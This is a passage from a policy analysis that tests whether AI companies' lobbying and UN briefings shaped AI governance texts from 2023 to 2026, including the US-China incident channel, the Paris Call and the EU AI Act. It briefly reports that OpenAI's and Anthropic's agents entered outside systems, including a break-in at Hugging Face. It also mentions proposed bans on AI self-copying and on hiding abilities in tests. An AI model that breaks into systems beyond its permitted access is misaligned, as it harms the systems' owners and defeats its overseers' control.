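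The dates are another problem, because governments concluded the first three treaties between 1987 and 1994, when the Cold War was ending and American power was unusually great. Cottier thinks the political changes of 1989 "changed the rules of the game" on intellectual property, although Taubman notes that the decisive negotiating mandate came in April, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. The cybercrime convention is the only recent case and the one where companies did worst. They may have had a weaker strategy, or it may have become harder for Western companies to get what they want from a UN treaty.

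Witnesses have their own interests as well. The World Trade Organization published the TRIPS negotiators' recollections, and negotiators who describe the outcome as balanced are also defending their own work. Pratt was still campaigning for stronger rules when he called the agreement inadequate, so he had a reason to play down how much his side had won.

A comparison within one negotiation avoids some of these difficulties. Pfizer helped lead campaigns for both intellectual property and investment rules in the same round of trade talks. In her 2003 book, Sell describes the intellectual property campaign as a great success and the investment campaign as a disappointment. The company, its government and the period were the same, so Pfizer's money and access cannot explain the difference. Sell suggests that organisation may partly explain it. The successful campaigns on intellectual property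 and financial services both used small, purpose-built groups that bypassed the usual trade associations. Governments may also have guarded their control over foreign investment more closely, in which case better organisation would not have helped Pfizer much.

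## What AI companies' engagement has changed so far

The drug companies that campaigned for TRIPS waited eight years for their treaty. AI companies have been briefing the Security Council for a little over three, so they are unlikely to have changed a binding international rule yet. But they have been close to several recent declarations, agreements and laws. The same four tests can help judge whether they deserve credit or blame for these, although the evidence is thinner because few of the negotiators have published drafts or recollections.

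### Clark's briefing and the rise of testing

Jack Clark argued in July 2023 that governments needed reliable ways to test AI, and within nine months many of them had agreed that testing mattered. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which gave developers of frontier systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to evaluate models. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States. One paragraph encourages countries to evaluate and test systems for risks before anyone uses them.

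The dates make it hard to credit the briefing with any of this. The UK government's press release *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, issued on the morning Clark spoke, mentions that the prime minister had announced the safety summit a month earlier. Britain had also launched a taskforce on the most capable models, with an initial £100 million and safety research as one of its main jobs. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised the British government early access to their models. So Britain was already paying for roughly the work Clark recommended, with help from his own company.

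Similarly, in the United States, the White House announced three days after the briefing that seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised to let independent experts test their systems before release. Officials had already been discussing such promises with the companies since at least May.

The wording is also weak evidence of Clark's influence, because "testing" is a common word. A US government framework for managing AI risk used it throughout in January 2023, and the G7's code of conduct asked for internal and external testing that October. Clark's more distinctive idea was that testing would reduce the advantage companies have over governments. That idea would be better evidence, but it is hard to find in the Assembly's resolution, which is largely about spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries.

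Anthropic probably influenced British and American thinking about testing in 2023 through its meetings with officials and the access it gave them. The briefing could at most have brought the idea of testing to governments that had no such meetings, such as those of Gabon and Ecuador, which were on the Council that year. Neither is known to have acted on it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

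The September 2026 briefing seems to have a much better claim. Three company leaders asked for faster reporting of AI incidents, and two days later the United States and China agreed to tell each other about them. But the longer sequence gives a different impression:

- **13–15 May:** Trump and Xi met in Beijing. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic part of the two countries' strategic dialogue.
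- **20 September:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met the Chinese vice premier in New York, Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.
- **23 September:** Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed the Security Council. Xi's state visit to the United States began the same day.
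- **25 September:** The White House announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.
- **26 September:** China confirmed both in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The American proposal was public three days before the executives spoke, so Trump and Xi would still have had it to consider that week even if France had cancelled the Council meeting. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the same order of events, with American officials announcing the incident line before the two leaders met.

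A briefing can still help an existing proposal by persuading a doubtful official or improving the terms. Evidence that this happened would be a draft from before 23 September and a later one containing words from the briefing, or an account from an official on either side who remembered the speeches making a difference. No such drafts or account are public. Amodei's suggested threshold, incidents "significant to global security", resembles Bessent's, but Bessent's was public first.

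There were several other reasons for a deal. In May, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, included one explanation of why China might want one. American companies could build powerful hacking tools and refuse to sell them to China, which would leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. The trade negotiations were another reason. China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, and an incident line gave both presidents something to announce.

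The companies' disclosures over the summer may have had more effect than what they said in New York. By 10 September, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had entered outside systems were adding to pressure for regulation in the United States, the EU and the UN, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026). An American official who wanted a warning system could point to real cases. It would be odd for the companies to take credit for this influence, since their own systems had caused the incidents.

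### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent said that in the next round, in addition to the incident channel, he wanted the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing was one of the companies' main requests, so an agreement on it would have been some evidence of their influence. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

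Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The main result on AI concerned armed forces. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in one place that the agreement covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that it covers only the launch of a "major military operation". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone would break the first version of the agreement but probably not the second.

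The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article doesn't mention a military agreement or the incident channel. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions shared tests, named contacts or a threshold for alerts.

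The executives' reported requests to the Council did not cover military AI, so the November result fails the text test completely. The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel may prove useful, but it is a political promise between two governments, and no treaty obliges either to use it.

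### The call of 21 September and the Paris Call

Two days before the briefing, 22 leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), released by the President of the Republic of Finland. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
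2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

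In their first request, the leaders asked companies to write protocols that include mandatory tests, but a test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Most of the signatories head governments that could pass a law imposing that penalty.

At the launch, the signatories came from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and the European Commission. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 the next day. The original list did not include the United States or China, where almost all frontier developers are based. Britain, France and Russia were also absent, so no government with a Security Council veto supported the first version.

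The briefing cannot have caused the leaders' text, which came out before it, but the companies' earlier warnings could plausibly have done so. The leaders' requests cover the same three subjects, in the same order, as Amodei's essay of 12 September. Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026) summarised those subjects as independent evaluators, shared standards and international cooperation. The leaders' introduction also cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks, and diplomatic texts rarely acknowledge company leaders in this way.

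Still, nine days is a short time to draft a text and clear it with 20 governments, so the work had probably begun before Amodei's essay. The introduction mentions incidents before executives. The most ambitious request, for an international institution, is closer to what OpenAI proposed in 2023 and to many academics' proposals than to anything in Amodei's essay. The executives' warnings probably made it easier for leaders to sign, but there is much less reason to think the warnings shaped the requests.

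France followed its Council meeting with another text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It resulted from a meeting on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration and promised to have ways to shut their systems down, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

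This is the change most likely to have resulted from the September 2026 briefing. The same government organised both events, 47 days apart, and incident alerts were the only measure all four briefers had wanted. In *Finland's AI Safety Push*, Teige (2026) also describes a pledge to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, which matches Amodei's request for common tests.

But the 21 September call had already covered testing and incident reports, and France may have planned the Council meeting and the Paris meeting as one campaign. The wording is also weak evidence of the companies' influence. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes the line that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Altman had told the Council something similar, but the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue had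 made a similar point in their summary two weeks before he spoke. The Paris Call is voluntary, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit, complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

### Britain's plan and the UN's own texts

Britain has kept to the promise Ed Miliband made at the September briefing about its G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, it still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

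Miliband also gave the most favourable testimony in the AI record when he said of the executives that "they are right". He was endorsing their warnings, but did not say they had given him the idea for the G20, which his officials had probably prepared beforehand. Britain has long done this kind of work, and started a discussion of AI principles in the G7 in 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist.

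The plan may produce better evidence next year. If the G20 adopts standards for measuring AI capabilities, someone can compare them with Altman's request and with whatever OpenAI sends to British officials in the meantime. The United States is still the main obstacle. Trump used his visit to Shenzhen to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

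The UN itself has produced even fewer outcomes that company engagement could have affected. The Security Council appears to have adopted no resolution or presidential statement on frontier AI by early December 2026. Michael Kratsios had warned the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. The General Assembly's main texts on AI all came before the September 2026 briefing. Of these, companies most plausibly influenced the 2025 resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, through their few employees on the advisory body, but that resolution gives companies no duties.

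### The Council of Europe's treaty

The binding rules on AI come from Europe. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign when it opened for signature that September. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it binds only those that ratify it.

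Countries that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes assessing risks, being open about how they use AI, and giving people a way to challenge decisions that harm them. A draft from early 2023 applied such duties to both public bodies and private companies. Under Article 3 of the final text, countries must apply them to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a country must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's duties or by taking "other appropriate measures".

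The choice makes a big practical difference. Suppose two countries join the treaty, and each has a developer that sells a chatbot to the public. The first country applies the full duties, so its developer has to assess the chatbot's effects on human rights. The second decides that its existing consumer law and some official guidance are appropriate measures, so its developer may have no new legal duties. Both countries are complying with the treaty, provided the second can argue that its measures fit the treaty's purpose.

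Companies benefited from this, but that doesn't show they caused it. The news site Euractiv, which followed the negotiation closely, reported that the United States led the push to exempt private companies, with support from a few other governments outside the EU. The European Commission wanted companies covered. Dozens of civil society organisations also asked negotiators not to exempt them, and the option in Article 3 was the compromise.

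The American government had its own reasons to want the exemption. A treaty that imposed new duties on American companies would probably have needed new laws from Congress, and perhaps the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The option to use "other appropriate measures" let the government sign without either. American companies may also have asked for the exemption in private, much as companies lobbied their own government over TRIPS. But no frontier developer is known to have supplied the wording of Article 3, and no negotiator is known to have credited one with it.

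Companies also probably didn't influence the text by attending drafting sessions. Industry and civil society had observers on the negotiating committee, but in early 2023 governments moved the drafting into a group that observers could not attend. According to Euractiv, the United States had asked for this. The treaty's duties on companies did become weaker, but the evidence suggests that governments weakened them.

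### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

Companies' influence is better documented for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with duties that depended on what an AI system was for. A system that sorts job applications, for example, would be "high-risk", and its provider would have to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system met the requirements before selling it. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 didn't fit this scheme because people could use it for almost anything. During 2022 legislators considered treating many such models as high-risk.

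OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and that September the company sent EU officials a seven-page paper. Time magazine obtained the documents through freedom of information requests and reported on them in June 2023, shortly after Altman had toured the world calling for regulation. OpenAI argued in the paper, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways, and wanted the law to focus on those uses. It also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work. It thought requiring labels on such content would be enough.

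OpenAI got both of these. The final law, adopted in 2024, does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default and has no high-risk category for realistic text or images. Providers must mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and users of the technology must disclose deepfakes.

This passes the timing test easily, and the match with the text is close. The other two tests are harder to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson told Time that the company had commented at the request of EU policymakers, but no EU negotiator seems to have said publicly that its paper changed the law. Google and Microsoft, which were much larger and better connected in Brussels, had also lobbied against heavy duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal already classified systems by their use, so OpenAI was asking legislators to keep that design, which is easier than persuading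 them to adopt a new one.

The law then became stricter in a way that OpenAI's paper had not proposed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and quickly made general-purpose models a political issue. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, but he took this back within days. In June the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the companies that build general-purpose models.

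Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young developers, lobbied against the binding duties and nearly succeeded. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the duties with codes of conduct. The European Parliament refused, and in December the two sides agreed on two tiers of binding rules.

Under those rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Some models could pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

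Whether companies weakened the AI Act depends on the baseline. The final law is weaker than the toughest amendments of 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI, its larger rivals and the European start-ups all pushed to weaken it. But it is stronger than the 2021 proposal, which had no special duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT probably did more to bring about those duties than anything a company wrote.

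A kinder reading of OpenAI's paper is that high-risk rules designed for a recruitment tool would have suited a general-purpose model badly. The later rules on evaluation and incidents deal more directly with the dangers OpenAI says it worries about, but the company didn't ask for those rules in 2022. It described its own safety practices at length, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that the company was in effect asking to regulate itself. OpenAI already followed the practices in the final law, such as adversarial testing before release, to some extent, so they were easier for it to adopt than for a newcomer.

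### The red lines and their deadline

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", limits that no AI may cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists ten Nobel laureates among them. Maria Ressa announced the call at a UN meeting, and two days later Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, also asked the Security Council for red lines.

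Several people from frontier developers signed the call, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that the three companies' chief executives did not sign. The call is evidence of what some senior staff wanted, but the companies never committed to it.

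The signatories wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the deadline. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had agreed on no such red lines. What Bessent described after Shenzhen comes closest, since it would forbid a particular use of AI, but it has no published text or means of enforcement. The Paris Call has a text but is voluntary. CeSIA, which criticised the Paris Call, also helped organise the red lines call.

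Part of the problem was that the call specified no red lines. This made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagreed about the details, but it left governments fifteen months to choose the limits, define them and work out how to enforce them. Many of the same people had signed a more specific statement in 2024, which would have banned AI from carrying out cyberattacks on its own, copying itself without permission and hiding its abilities during tests. If governments had adopted that list, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have been its first test.

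The American position was the larger obstacle. Transformer predicted at the launch that the call was unlikely to lead to concrete rules, largely because of American opposition, and so far it has been right. The signatures of laboratory staff did not change that, and their chief executives' signatures probably would not have either, since Altman's and Amodei's requests to the Council a year later did not.

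### The cases side by side

| Case | Timing | Text | Testimony | Alternative causes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in government and UN texts after Clark's 2023 briefing | Fails for Britain, which was already funding the work; passes for the 2024 UN resolution | Weak: "testing" was already common | None for his point about testing | Britain's summit, White House talks with companies, earlier frameworks | No sign that the briefing mattered; Anthropic's private contacts may have |
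| US–China incident channel | Fails: Washington proposed it three days before the 2026 briefing | Similar threshold, but Bessent's was public first | None | Incidents, trade talks, China's worries about hacking | The briefing did not start it; no evidence that it changed the terms |
| Shenzhen statement on military AI | Passes | No match | None | Earlier US–China agreement on nuclear weapons | No company influence visible |
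| Call of 21 September 2026 | Fails for the briefing; passes for earlier warnings | Partial match with Amodei's essay | The introduction cites executives' warnings | Incidents, scientists' warnings, drafting that probably began earlier | Warnings probably helped leaders sign a non-binding text |
| Paris Call | Passes | Matches requests on incidents and testing | None yet | France's own campaign, the call of 21 September | The briefing may have contributed to a voluntary text |
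| Britain's G20 plan | Doubtful: probably prepared before the briefing | Too early to compare | Miliband endorsed the warnings, not a proposal | Britain's long interest in AI rules | Unproven, and no rule yet |
| UN resolution on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Passes: company staff sat on the advisory body | Matches two of the body's recommendations | None singling out company staff | Other experts, earlier proposals for a panel | A small share at most, in a text that gives companies no duties |
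| Council of Europe convention | Unknown | No known company wording | Reports credit the United States | American reluctance to accept new treaty duties | Duties on companies weakened, apparently by governments |
| EU AI Act | Passes | Close match on high-risk rules; none on the later duties | OpenAI confirms that it commented; no negotiator credits it | Larger companies' lobbying, the original proposal, ChatGPT | Companies probably helped to soften a binding law that still became stricter than first proposed |
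| Red lines call | Passes, but governments adopted no rule | Nothing to compare | None | American opposition explains the failure | No agreement by early December 2026 |
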